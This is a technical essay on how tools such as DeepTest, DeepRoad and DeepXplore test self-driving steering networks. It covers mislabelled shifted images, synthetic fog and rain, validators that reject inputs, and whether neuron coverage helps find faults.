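| 1 stands for 25° | Root mean square | 3.4° | 60 pixels and over | None |
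| Radians at the steering wheel | Mean square | 2.1° | 40 pixels and over | None |
| Radians at the steering wheel | Root mean square | 0.5° | All | 30 pixels and over |

Changing λ does not always change the result. On the 25° scale with a 10 m look-ahead, a perfect driver gets the same result on the 100-pixel test at every λ from 1 to 10. The driver passes if 0.06 is a mean square, because the smallest tolerance over that range is 6.1°, and fails if 0.06 is a root mean square, because the largest tolerance is then 4.7°.

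DeepTest's filter removes some of these false reports. For a perfect driver, the 100-pixel shift would raise the mean squared error by about 0.05 on the 25° scale, above the permitted 0.03, so DeepTest would discard every failure at that setting. But the filter passed one of the false positives that Tian and colleagues print, a 50-pixel shift given to the Epoch model.

The guided search bypasses the filter. It applies two changes at a time and returns each image it keeps to the pool for further changes. One image can therefore accumulate several shifts, shears and rotations, and its correct steering angle can be far from the driver's original one.

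### Models that pass by ignoring the change

Keeping the old label also lets bad steering pass the test. A model that outputs zero for the 100-pixel shift matches the driver's angle exactly, so DeepTest records no error at any tolerance. But a car pointing 10° away from the road at 50 km/h moves sideways about 2.5 m every second, so if the model didn't correct its heading, it would leave an ordinary lane in well under a second.

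False failures and false passes are linked. Suppose the correct angle changes by Δ and the tolerance is T. A perfect driver fails only if Δ exceeds T. Once Δ exceeds 2T, the test fails every output within T of the correct angle and passes only outputs farther away. Raising the tolerance enough to pass a perfect driver also passes more models that ignore the shift or respond too weakly.

A loose tolerance can hide a fault even when the transformation doesn't change the correct steering angle. *A Sequential Metamorphic Testing Framework for Understanding Automated Driving Systems* (Luu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with Autumn, one of the Udacity models. On a frame of an empty road, Autumn predicts a steering value of 0.02, slightly to the left. The prediction stays at 0.02 when the tester adds a red car ahead, but changes to −0.09, to the right, when the tester instead adds a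 blue car of the same size in the same place. Both tests pass because the tolerance is 0.12.

Luu and colleagues object that a car's colour should not change the side to which the model steers. Their method compares the results of several related tests, which shows a pattern that is hidden when each test is passed separately. The predictions for the red and blue cars differ by 0.11, so a direct comparison of those two images would also pass at the same tolerance. The pair stands out because the steering direction changes. A difference this small may be harmless on the road, but it shows that the model responds to something irrelevant.

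### Changing the expected answer together with the image

A tester can avoid both errors by changing the expected steering angle whenever the transformation changes the correct one. The relation becomes f(τ(i)) = −f(i) for a mirrored image and f(τ(i)) = f(i) + Δ for a shift, where Δ is the correction from a formula such as pure pursuit. The tool then applies its tolerance to the difference between the model's output and this new angle. In the worked example, a perfect driver who steers 5.7° has no error, and a model that still steers straight has an error of 5.7°.

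People training steering models made this correction long before DeepTest. Pomerleau's thesis describes how ALVINN's software turned each camera image into 14 others, as if the van were up to 0.6 m to one side and pointing up to 6° away from its true heading, and computed a new steering direction for each. The sharpest turn the network could output usually had a radius of 30 m, and the software rejected any combination of shift and rotation that called for a sharper one. The 28 m arc in the worked example would have been too sharp.

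Bojarski and colleagues applied the same principle to DAVE-2, labelling each altered image with a steering angle that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. Human drivers mostly keep to the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on frames from their driving never learns to recover from a mistake, and the car slowly drifts off the road. Cameras on the left and right of the car supplied real views from two off-centre positions. Software generated the views in between and all the rotations. These rotations represented changes in the car's heading, unlike DeepTest's, which tilted the picture. The team chose the size of each shift and rotation at random, with twice the spread measured in human drivers.

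Later accounts treat the correction as routine. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes pairing shifted views with commands that steer the vehicle back to the centre of the lane, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that such artificial images need recovery commands as their targets. The Towards Data Science tutorial *Teaching Cars To Drive Using Deep Learning* uses a cruder rule, adding a fixed amount to the steering angle for each pixel of sideways shift. This is a fair approximation for small shifts. In the worked example, each 10 pixels adds a little under 0.6°.

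Testing requires more precise images and labels than training does. DAVE-2's software treated everything below the horizon as lying on flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorted cars, poles, trees and buildings. Bojarski and colleagues found that these distortions caused little trouble in training. In a test, however, each distorted image or inaccurate label can produce a false failure report.

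Shifting an image also leaves a gap at its edge, because part of the new view lies outside the original frame. ALVINN's software at first filled this gap by smearing pixels sideways. The length of the smear was closely related to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove poorly on real images, which had no smear. Extending the road edges and lane lines along their own direction instead cut the average steering error on 100 real images by 37%. That experiment concerned training, but it shows that a network can respond strongly to an artefact at the edge of the frame. A tester who finds a failure on a shifted image should check whether the filled-in strip caused it.

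Even a careful correction gives a range of acceptable steering angles. In the measurements that Pomerleau cites, people driving normally at 50 km/h responded to being 1 m off course with arcs of 511 to 1,194 m radius, so the sharpest response was more than twice as sharp as the gentlest. A tester who knows the camera, the car and its speed can calculate Δ, but the tolerance must still allow for this variation.

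A weaker relation requires only that the model not steer further to the left when the road moves to the right in the frame. A tester can check this without knowing the field of view or the wheelbase, and a perfect driver will always satisfy it on a straight road. However, a model can pass while steering back far too gently.

Some changes to a scene require a response other than steering, such as braking. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that DeepTest and DeepRoad support only relations in which the output stays roughly the same. The paper's tool, RMT, lets a tester write an if-then rule in ordinary English. In one example, a pedestrian appears at the roadside and the car should slow down by at least 30%. A model that ignores the pedestrian fails this test but would pass one that required an unchanged speed.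 The traffic rules quoted in the paper require drivers to slow down but give no percentage, so the 30% is the tester's judgement and needs as much justification as any tolerance.

A closed-loop test can remove the need for a corrected steering angle. Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator that replays recorded video and redraws each frame from the position the car would have reached under the network's steering. The simulator records a failure when the car is more than one metre from the centre of the lane, so a model may correct its heading sharply or gently as long as the car stays within that limit. The redrawn frames still contain the distortions of the flat-ground method, so an unrealistic image can also cause a failure.

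## Synthetic fog, rain and snow in DeepTest and DeepRoad

Fog and rain produced 5,189 of DeepTest's 6,339 reports, or 82%. Adding weather leaves the road in the same place in the frame, so the driver's original steering angle is usually still reasonable. The main doubt is whether a camera could have recorded the images. Zhang and colleagues thought DeepTest's weather looked unrealistic and built DeepRoad partly to improve on it.

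### DeepRoad's criticism of DeepTest

Zhang and colleagues base their criticism on example images from the DeepTest paper. The fog looks to them like a dimmed copy of the original frame mixed with a smoke texture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The rain is a group of lines drawn over a dry scene, although real rain wets the camera or windscreen and blurs the view. Shifted images have black bands along their edges. They argue that such images make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from "the inadequacy of the testing technique itself". In their March 2018 preprint, they wrote more bluntly that "few test cases in DeepTest appear authentic".

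DeepTest's reference list supports the complaint. For its weather effects, DeepTest cites two Photoshop tutorials, one on adding "dramatic rain" to a photo and one on creating mist in atmospheric landscapes. A filter of this kind works on a flat image that does not record distances, so the fog cannot thicken correctly with distance unless someone supplies them.

Fog reduces an object's contrast more the farther away the object is. In the Koschmieder model, a standard formula for fog, an object at distance d keeps a fraction e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β is the density of the fog. If visibility is 100 m, meaning that 5% of the contrast remains at that distance, β is about 0.03 per metre. A lane marking 10 m away then keeps 74% of its contrast, and one 30 m away keeps 41%. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to draw fog in a test set for programs that estimate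 motion in video.

If a filter cuts contrast to 41% everywhere, the fog is right at 30 m, too thick at 10 m and far too thin at 100 m. The test would be harder than real fog for a model that steers by nearby lane markings and easier for one that steers by the distant road. Unrealistic fog can therefore hide faults as well as produce false failure reports.

The criticism does not show that any particular report is false. Epoch had 135 fog reports and Rambo had 4,112. If both models received the same images, most of those images probably still showed enough road to steer by, although Epoch's looser tolerance may explain part of the difference.

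### How DeepRoad generates rain and snow

DeepRoad learns the appearance of snow and rain from real video. Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from a 29-minute YouTube video and 1,000 frames of hard rain from a 69-minute one. They skipped frames nearly identical to their neighbours, removed rainy frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, and cropped and resized the rest to 320 by 240 pixels.

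These frames, along with sunny Udacity frames, train an image-translation network called UNIT. Nobody has the same road recorded from the same position in both sun and rain, so UNIT learns from unpaired images. It has three kinds of component, with one of each for sunny images and one of each for rainy images:

- An encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers. UNIT assumes that a sunny view and a rainy view of the same scene should produce the same list.
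- A generator turns such a list back into an image of its own weather type.
- A discriminator tries to tell real images of its weather type from generated ones.

DeepRoad trains each encoder and generator pair to reproduce the images it receives. It also trains the generators to make images that the discriminators classify as real, and trains the whole system so that an image translated from sun to rain and back matches the original. After training, DeepRoad makes a rainy test image by passing a sunny frame through the sunny encoder and then the rainy generator.

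None of these goals involves steering. The round trip encourages UNIT to preserve the scene, but it doesn't guarantee that the rainy image in the middle shows the road correctly. For example, the generator could draw a hedge where there was a kerb, as long as the return trip restored the kerb. *Preserving Semantic and Temporal Consistency for Unpaired Video-to-Video Translation* (2019) found that the earlier translation methods it compared sometimes made similar errors, turning one type of object into another.

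DeepRoad then runs the steering model on each sunny frame and its translated version. If the two outputs differ by more than the chosen bound, the paper calls this an "inconsistent behaviour".

### What DeepRoad found

Zhang and colleagues give counts for three Udacity models at four bounds.

| Weather | Model | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
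| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The counts add up to 23,453 at 10° and 16,256 at 40°. The Autumn model accounts for 72% of the first total and 95% of the second, much as Rambo dominates DeepTest's fog result. Without Autumn, the total falls from 6,539 at 10° to 738 at 40°.

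The paper does not state how many frames it tested in each kind of weather, so the failure rates are uncertain. The two sunny recordings have 15,212 and 5,614 frames. Autumn's 5,279 failures in rain would be a failure rate of 94% if only the shorter recording was used, but 25% if both were.

It is also unclear how serious a 10° difference is. If the models' outputs are steering-wheel angles, as the Udacity sample data suggest, a 10° difference changes the angle of the front wheels by less than 1°. Zhang and colleagues write that Autumn or Chauffeur could hit the kerb or oncoming cars in rain or snow, but their tests were offline.

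Autumn's count for rain is 5,279 at every bound from 10° to 40°, so each rainy image either left the predicted steering angle within 10° of the original or changed it by more than 40°. If rain simply made the road harder to see, some differences should fall between those values, as 639 of Chauffeur's 710 do.

A gap like this could come from a fault in the test software, an input that Autumn could not process properly, or a mistake in the table. The preprint has the same four numbers, so any copying error was already there and went uncorrected in the conference version. A plot of all the differences for Autumn would show whether the failures cluster around one extreme steering value. Such a cluster would suggest a technical problem.

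### Applying DeepRoad's standard to DeepRoad

DeepRoad says that its snowy and rainy scenes "can hardly be distinguished from genuine ones". It prints examples beside YouTube frames and lets readers judge, a method it admits is "less objective", but it did not test whether people could tell the two apart. It considered an automatic measure, the Inception Score, but cites work showing that the score is a poor guide for comparing image generators. DeepRoad therefore relies on how a few printed images look, both to support the realism of its own scenes and to criticize DeepTest.

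They also concede that trees or cars may vanish from generated images, and that this may threaten the validity of the tests. A missing roadside tree probably wouldn't change the correct steering angle, but a missing car might if the driver in the original recording was steering around it. The paper does not report how often objects vanish.

The source videos may also differ in lighting as well as weather. The preprint's reference list includes the snow video under the title "Driving on snow - greenville, nc 1-4-2018 at 7:00am", which is around dawn there in early January. Zhang and colleagues find it interesting that one generated snow scene has a dark sky and light in front of the car. UNIT may have learned dim light and headlights along with snow, so a failure on such an image could be due to darkness rather than snow. A test meant to isolate the effect of snow should use snowy and sunny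 videos recorded at similar times of day.

The title of the rain video is "Rain on a car roof - 1 hour - asmr", which suggests that its maker intended it for relaxation. All 1,000 rainy frames come from this one video, so the generator was trained on rain from a single windscreen and a single spell of rain. Removing the frames with wipers probably made training easier, but drivers use wipers in hard rain, and a camera behind the windscreen will often record them. More recent generators include wipers. *RealWeather* (2026), which translates the weather in driving videos, produces wiper effects, drops on the windscreen, splashes and reflections on wet roads.

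DeepRoad's images may still be much more realistic than DeepTest's. The RMT paper later re-created both tools' rain, but its versions may differ from the original images.

### The validator rejects real rain

DeepRoad's other component is its validator, intended for a moving car in which the driver can take over when it rejects an image. Zhang and colleagues define a valid input as one drawn from the same distribution as the training images. They approximate this with distances, in the following steps:

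1. Shrink each image to 120 by 90 pixels and pass it through VGGNet, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.
2. Take VGGNet's internal measurements of the image's content, along with correlations between measurements that capture its texture.
3. Compress all of these into three numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most.
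4. Average the distances from the image to its 100 nearest neighbours among 600 sampled training images, and reject the image if the average is above a threshold.

DeepRoad tested its validator on 600 real images of each weather type. At a threshold of 2.5, the validator rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The sunny images came from Udacity's test recordings, so the validator would have blocked steering on about one in five ordinary frames. DeepRoad calls these rejected frames outliers.

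The validator would probably do worse in a car than these results suggest. Zhang and colleagues discuss the 2.5 threshold while describing the distances for these same images, and they report no check on new ones. The rainy and snowy images also came from YouTube and the sunny ones from Udacity, so the validator may have partly detected differences in camera, video compression or landscape. A fairer test would include sunny frames from the YouTube cameras.

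The result for one image also depends on which others arrive with it, because the compression step uses the new images together with the training sample. DeepRoad uses a batch of 600 new images because a single one would have too little influence. At 20 frames a second, a car would need 30 seconds to collect a batch.

Zhang and colleagues ran the validator only on real images, so it filtered none of the failures in their table. It would probably have rejected nearly all of the generated rain images, if these resembled the YouTube frames as closely as the researchers say. DeepRoad therefore tests whether the model steers in rain as it does in sun, but its validator treats rain as an input on which the model should not steer at all.

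### Failures in weather the model never saw

The two components are compatible because they serve different purposes. A model that steers badly in real rain has a genuine fault if its makers intend it to drive in rain. If they intend it only for dry roads, its steering in rain matters less than whether the car detects the rain and hands over control in time.

Thousands of failures in rain may show only that the model's training data had no rain, which a developer could learn from the list of training videos. Zhang and colleagues expect a larger dataset and a more complex model to greatly reduce the number of inconsistent behaviours.

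Synthetic rain images contain two things unfamiliar to the model, the rain and the traces left by the image generator, such as blurred edges or odd textures, and either could cause a failure. With UNIT, a tester can separate the two by passing a sunny frame through the sunny encoder and then the sunny generator, which redraws the image without changing the weather. If the model's steering changes on the redrawn image, the generator is at least part of the cause. The DeepRoad papers do not report this control.

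The equivalent for DeepTest would be real foggy frames with a human driver's steering angles. If Rambo steered well on those and badly on frames with Photoshop fog, most of the 4,112 fog reports would look false.

### How much the method of adding weather matters

Chauffeur is the only model that both tools tested. In rain, DeepTest reported 650 failures for it at λ = 5, and DeepRoad reported 710 at 10° but only 175 at 20°. The similar counts of 650 and 710 are little evidence of agreement between the two very different kinds of synthetic rain, because the tools make different comparisons with different tolerances and neither paper gives the number of rainy images.

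*TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of traffic-light detectors, measured how many synthetic weather images people find unnatural. It altered images from two datasets in twelve ways. The rain, snow and fog came from a software library that lays an effect over the picture, much as DeepTest's filters do. The study scored four detectors by mean average precision, a standard measure of how accurately a program finds and labels objects. The score fell by 42.6% on average for the weather group, which also included lens flare, and by 50.3% for fog.

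People then inspected the altered images from one dataset, which took two person-months. After several rounds of practice on a sample of 6,000, two reviewers reached strong agreement (a kappa of 0.845). They judged fewer than 10% of the rainy images unnatural, but between 32% and 56% for both snow and fog. In most of the unnatural snow and fog images, the snow or fog hid the traffic lights completely, even from people.

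Lu and colleagues say it seems meaningless to expect a detector to find such lights. After they removed the unnatural images, the original detectors lost less accuracy. Some of the detectors' apparent weakness in bad weather therefore came from images that could not fairly test them.

The proportions found in the study may not hold for steering, because a small traffic light is easier to hide than a road and the study used only one method for each kind of weather. But the study shows that the share of bad images can differ greatly between rain and fog made with the same software, so a manual check of DeepTest's rain would be weak evidence about its fog.

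### Models that compare successive frames

Autumn and Rambo, the two models with the most failures, both take their input from changes between frames, which synthetic weather can easily corrupt. This may explain many of their failures, but neither the DeepTest paper nor the DeepRoad paper tests the idea.

Rambo's input is the simpler of the two, consisting of differences between successive greyscale frames, as Oinar and Kim describe. Suppose a tester adds fog by mixing each frame I with a fog layer F, so that the new frame is (1 − a)I + aF, where a is the strength of the fog. The difference between two foggy frames is then

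(1 − a)(I₂ − I₁) + a(F₂ − F₁)

The first part is the real change in the scene, at reduced strength, and the second is the change in the fog layer. The second part is zero if the tester uses the same layer on both frames, but it can be much larger than the first if the tester draws a new layer each time. For example, suppose a is 0.5, a typical pixel changes by 5 grey levels as the car moves, and the fog texture varies randomly by about 20 levels. The real change shrinks to 2.5 levels, while the fog adds random variation of about 14 levels.

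Third, the tester could alter only the newest frame and leave the earlier ones clear. Each method affects Rambo's input differently, but Tian and colleagues do not state which one they used.

| How the tester adds weather | Effect of fog on Rambo's input | Effect of rain lines on Rambo's input |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer on every frame | The real changes become fainter | The lines mostly cancel out |
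| New layer on every frame | Random texture covers the picture | Lines from every frame appear |
| Newest frame only | A faint image of the whole scene appears | One set of lines appears |

Rambo had 4,112 reports in fog but only 27 in rain. Drawing new rain lines on every frame should have disturbed its input too, so the low rain count is some evidence against that version of the explanation. The other two versions fit the counts better, because fog changes every pixel while thin rain lines change only a few. Rambo may also steer badly when contrast is low, which would be a real fault.

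Autumn uses optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. It feeds this estimate to the network as a colour image, with hue for direction and brightness for speed. DeepRoad translates each frame separately, and UNIT's training goals don't require neighbouring frames to match. If a patch of generated snow on the verge changes shape from one frame to the next, the optical-flow program may detect movement that never happened. The 2019 paper on video translation found flicker between frames in all the earlier methods it compared.

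Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that Autumn does worse because it does not use information from earlier frames. This seems to conflict with their own description of the model as using optical flow, which requires at least two frames. According to Oinar and Kim, Autumn also averages several previous flow images.

Chauffeur's results fit the flicker explanation. The model also uses many earlier frames, but it extracts features from each one separately before combining them, so flicker does not enter its input as false movement. It had far fewer failures than Autumn in both kinds of weather. But these are only two models, and they differ in many other ways.

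There is also evidence that rain could make Autumn fail even without flicker. Oei and colleagues rendered rain and snow as particles moving along realistic three-dimensional paths, which kept the weather consistent from frame to frame. They ran nine optical-flow programs on clean and altered versions of the same video and measured how much the estimated movement changed. Of the 20 alterations they tried, rain caused the largest average change in all nine programs. For RAFT, a widely used program, the average change was 42 pixels in rain, 2 in fog and 0.9 for a change in brightness.

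Part of that change is legitimate, because raindrops do move across the picture. The study did not include Autumn or any other steering model, but it suggests that real rain might badly disturb Autumn's input. If so, many of DeepRoad's reports could reflect a genuine fault even if the images were flawed.

### An experiment that could decide the question

To separate these explanations, a tester could make two versions of the same sunny recordings, one with weather drawn independently in each frame and one with weather that moves consistently through the scene. Both would have the same average thickness of fog or number of raindrops. The tester would run Autumn and Rambo on both versions, along with Epoch, which serves as a control because it looks at one frame at a time.

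If frame-by-frame drawing causes the failures, Autumn and Rambo should fail much less often on the consistent version, while Epoch's results should hardly change. If Autumn fails equally often on both versions, the flicker explanation is wrong, and the cause is more likely to be the rain itself or a fault in the test software. A third version, with weather added only to the newest frame, would show whether that mistake could produce Rambo's many failures in fog and few in rain.

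Consistent weather is easier to generate now than in 2018. *RealWeather* scores its translated videos on consistency over time as well as realism. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) describes a check that grades the flicker in short clips, typically of eight frames, as none, mild or strong.

It is harder to check that the consistent version is consistent, because falling rain and snow are supposed to change between frames. *muSync-GS* (2026), a method for generating driving videos with weather hazards, tests for flicker by lining up neighbouring frames and comparing two fixed areas at the roadside. Raindrops and snowflakes also cross those areas, so the score mixed intended movement with unwanted flicker, and the paper left it out of the main comparison. A tester could avoid this by generating the wet or snowy background first, measuring its flicker, and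 then adding the falling drops or flakes.

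## Test generators that search for unusual inputs

Some test generators search for unusual inputs by making many candidate images, running the model on each and keeping the ones that produce new behaviour. In contrast, a tool that adds fog or rotates an image at fixed settings makes the same images whatever model it tests. Searching tends to raise the share of invalid inputs, because an impossible image is often an easy way to make a model behave unusually.

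Searching for unusual inputs can greatly increase the share that are invalid. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 candidate images are invalid. The search keeps 20% of the invalid images, which resemble nothing in the training data, but only 2% of the valid ones. The test set then contains 20 invalid images and 18 valid ones, so more than half of it is invalid, compared with a tenth of the candidates. If the tool then makes new candidates from the images it kept, the invalid share can rise further.

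### Neuron coverage and DeepTest's guided search

Most of these searches try to raise neuron coverage, a measure that Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network. It counts as activated if its output for an image is above a chosen threshold. The neuron coverage of a test set is

(neurons activated by at least one image) / (all neurons in the network)

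Measuring the share of a network's neurons that tests activate is an idea from ordinary software testing, where programmers measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. Counting lines is useless for a network. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, ten random inputs ran 100% of the code of every model but never activated more than 34% of its neurons. Counting neurons also has a limit, because a line of code that no test runs may contain a mistake, but a single neuron has no correct output of its own. High neuron coverage therefore shows that the tests were varied in some sense, but not that they included the inputs on which the network is likely to fail.

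DeepTest's guided search works as follows:

1. Put all the seed images on a stack, a pile from which the program always takes the top item.
2. Take the top image and apply two transformations to it, favouring those that have already worked on this image.
3. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier image did, save it as a test and put it on top of the stack.
4. Keep trying new pairs of transformations on the same image. After a set number of failures, go back to step 2.

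Because the newest image is on top, the search alters it again before returning to the remaining seed images. An image from the third round has six alterations. Two 20° rotations in the same direction add up to 40°, more than the search allows in a single rotation. If a shift pushes a stretch of road out of the frame, no later step can restore it. The search does not limit the total alteration, and Tian and colleagues do not report how many alterations their images have.

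The guided search is good at raising coverage. For the part of Chauffeur that processes images, 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons. Applying single transformations to these seeds produced 7,000 images and raised coverage to 75%. The guided search reached 88% with only 254 images.

Coverage is less clearly a useful target for steering models. Tian and colleagues support its use with correlations between coverage and the steering angle, which were 0.78 for Epoch but −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo. Even a strong correlation with the steering angle would not show that coverage is related to steering *errors*.

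### Following gradients away from the seed image

DeepTest picks its alterations largely at random, but DeepXplore calculates how to change the image. A network's gradient shows how a small change in each pixel would affect a chosen output. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, whereas DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the image.

The tool needs at least two models trained for the same task. It starts from a seed image that they all assign to the same class c. It then picks one model, j, and a neuron, n, that no test has yet activated, and changes the image x in small steps to increase

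Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x)

The sum runs over all models k except j. F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, f_n(x) is the output of the neuron, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance the goals. Increasing this total keeps the other models at their original answer, pushes model j away from it and activates the neuron. The search stops when the models disagree, and DeepXplore counts the image as a potential error.

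Disagreement between separately trained models is not evidence of a fault when the input is invalid, because there is little reason to expect the models to agree about an image with no correct answer. Pei and colleagues try to keep the images realistic by allowing only three kinds of change: an even change in brightness, changes inside one small rectangle (as if something blocked part of the camera), and many tiny black squares that imitate dirt on the lens.

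Pei and colleagues also ran the search on handwritten digits with and without the coverage term. In three experiments, the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and moved the generated images 7% to 30% further from their seed images. The number of disagreements fell by 12%, from 2,394 to 2,114. Pei and colleagues interpret the greater distance as greater diversity, but it also means that the tool altered the seed images more, so the coverage term could make invalid images more likely.

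*DLFuzz* (2018) describes a similar search that needs only one model. The search alters an image to raise neuron coverage and reports an error if the model's prediction changes. This check relies on a metamorphic relation, which requires the prediction to stay the same.

Some later coverage measures are defined so that unusual inputs raise them. Neuron boundary coverage, for example, counts outputs above or below the range that a neuron produced on the training images. The search in *DeepHunter* (2018) raised this measure from 0.7% to 10.3% for one network and from 0.04% to 3.1% for another. Both realistic but unfamiliar images and meaningless patterns can raise it.

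### How many generated digits were invalid

Dola, with Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa, measured how many invalid inputs these searches produce. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on eight networks that recognise digits, four trained on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and four on SVHN (colour images of digits in natural scenes). DeepConcolic combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that would activate a chosen neuron. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 seed images per data set, and DeepConcolic started from one.

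The validator was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and redraw them. The team trained it on the same images as the digit networks. It judges an image in four steps:

1. An encoder converts the image into a short list of numbers, with a range of likely values for each.
2. The program draws a sample from those ranges.
3. A decoder converts the sample into a prediction of the image, with a mean and a spread.
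4. The program calculates how probable the original image is under that prediction. This is the reconstruction probability.

A normal digit gets a high reconstruction probability because the autoencoder has learned to redraw digits. The validator rejects images whose probability falls below a threshold. The team chose the threshold that best separated digits from examples of invalid images, using pictures of clothes for MNIST and CIFAR10 photographs of animals and vehicles for SVHN. The validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of real MNIST digits and 2.4% of real SVHN digits, and it wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothes and 6.2% of the CIFAR10 photographs.

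On average, the validator rejected 42% of the generated images, but the share varied enormously.

| Tool and type of change | Invalid on MNIST | Invalid on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, brightness | 94% and 63% for two networks, under 1% for the other two | Fewer than with the other two constraints, on average |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | Over 90% | More than with brightness |
| DeepXplore, black squares | Under 1% | More than with brightness |
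| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% for three networks, under 1% for the fourth | 9% to 20% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% | 100% |

The 42% depends on which tools the study included. If the five rows count equally, DeepConcolic contributes 20 of the 42 percentage points, and the other four average about 28%. The rate also varies by network. The same brightness constraint gave 94% for one network and under 1% for another, probably because the search had to change the brightness much further to make some networks disagree. A rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

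Invalid images can also inflate coverage. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly runs the code that checks for errors, so it adds little to the coverage of the rest. A network has no separate error-checking code, and valid and invalid images activate many of the same neurons. In one example, 100 valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of a network's 52 neurons, and adding 100 invalid images raised this to 42. Another 100 valid images might also have activated some of the remaining neurons, so part of that increase may come from the larger test set.

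Dola's team reports that invalid tests had at least as much coverage as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This overstates the effect, because a third of the 96 comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. In the published tables, the problem is serious for DeepXplore, where invalid tests have strictly higher coverage in 24 of 32 comparisons, and much smaller for DLFuzz, where they do in only 5 of 32.

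### Unlikely images that people can still read

In this study, an image is "invalid" if it is unlikely under one learned model of the data, even if a person could read the digit. MNIST digits are white on a black background, so brightening an image evenly turns the background grey. A person can still read the digit easily, but the autoencoder may reject the image because none of its training images had a grey background.

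The validator's low error rates don't refute this objection, because telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than deciding when an altered digit is no longer readable.

The team repeated the test with PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model. On MNIST, the autoencoder had rejected at most 46% of DLFuzz's images for any network, but PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. On SVHN, the share rejected rose from 9–20% to more than 60%. Yet both validators were almost perfect at separating MNIST digits from clothes. Validators that do well on that test can therefore judge altered digits very differently, so the 42% could have been much higher or lower with another validator. Riccio and Tonella later asked people to judge generated images, a more direct way to find out whether they are recognisable.

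To get more valid images, Dola's team added the reconstruction probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximizes. From the same seed images, the modified search produced 5.6 times as many valid images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. However, the team used the same autoencoder to guide the search and to check validity. The experiment shows that the search can produce more images that pass the autoencoder's check, but not that people would find them more realistic.

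### Whether raising coverage finds more faults

A high rate of invalid inputs might be acceptable if increasing coverage helped testers find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They started with two standard adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network gives a wrong answer. They added a term that evens out the activity within a layer, so that less active neurons fire more and coverage usually rises. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They calculated how coverage related to the attacks' success rate, which they treated as the defect detection rate, and to the naturalness of the images.

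They measured naturalness with two automatic scores that rely on a network trained on photographs. The Inception Score is high when the network confidently assigns each image to one class and the whole set covers many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of the generated images with those of the originals, and a lower value means the two sets are more alike. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so the team left MNIST out of this measurement.

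Higher coverage was mostly associated with worse results. Of 64 correlations between coverage and defects, 33 were negative and two were strongly positive. Of the 64 between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and one was strongly positive. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the added term to 35% with the term at its strongest. Any second goal that competes with the first would probably cause some of that fall. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and do not mean coverage is useless, but they warn against using it as the goal of a search.

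An image with a low naturalness score can still be valid. One of the attacks changed each pixel by at most 10% to 30% of its range, and people could probably still recognise many of the images.

Later studies mostly support the scepticism about coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison with a larger model and sharper images, and again found coverage-driven methods less effective than gradient-based attacks. However, retraining on gradient-based attacks did not repair the failures that coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches may find different weaknesses. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies in which coverage had no significant correlation with the number of misclassified natural images, though coverage rose with adversarial images. But *NPC*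 (2022) found that neuron coverage increased as test sets included more misclassified natural images.

### Evidence from driving models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers. Two of these studies included driving models, but none measured the share of invalid images among generated road scenes.

Pei and colleagues used DeepXplore to test three steering models trained on Udacity data. Starting from 2,000 seed images and changing only the brightness, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per model. In one example, a model correctly steers left on the original image but turns right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. The example is convincing because slight darkening does not change the correct steering, but Pei and colleagues do not report how much the brightness changed in the other road images.

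Harel-Canada and colleagues included two of the same model designs. The correlations between coverage and defects ranged from −0.45 to 0.30, so raising coverage was at best a weak guide to failures. They also defined steering defects very strictly, dividing the angles into 2° intervals and counting any prediction outside the correct interval as a defect. An output of 1.1° could therefore be a defect when the correct angle was 0.9°.

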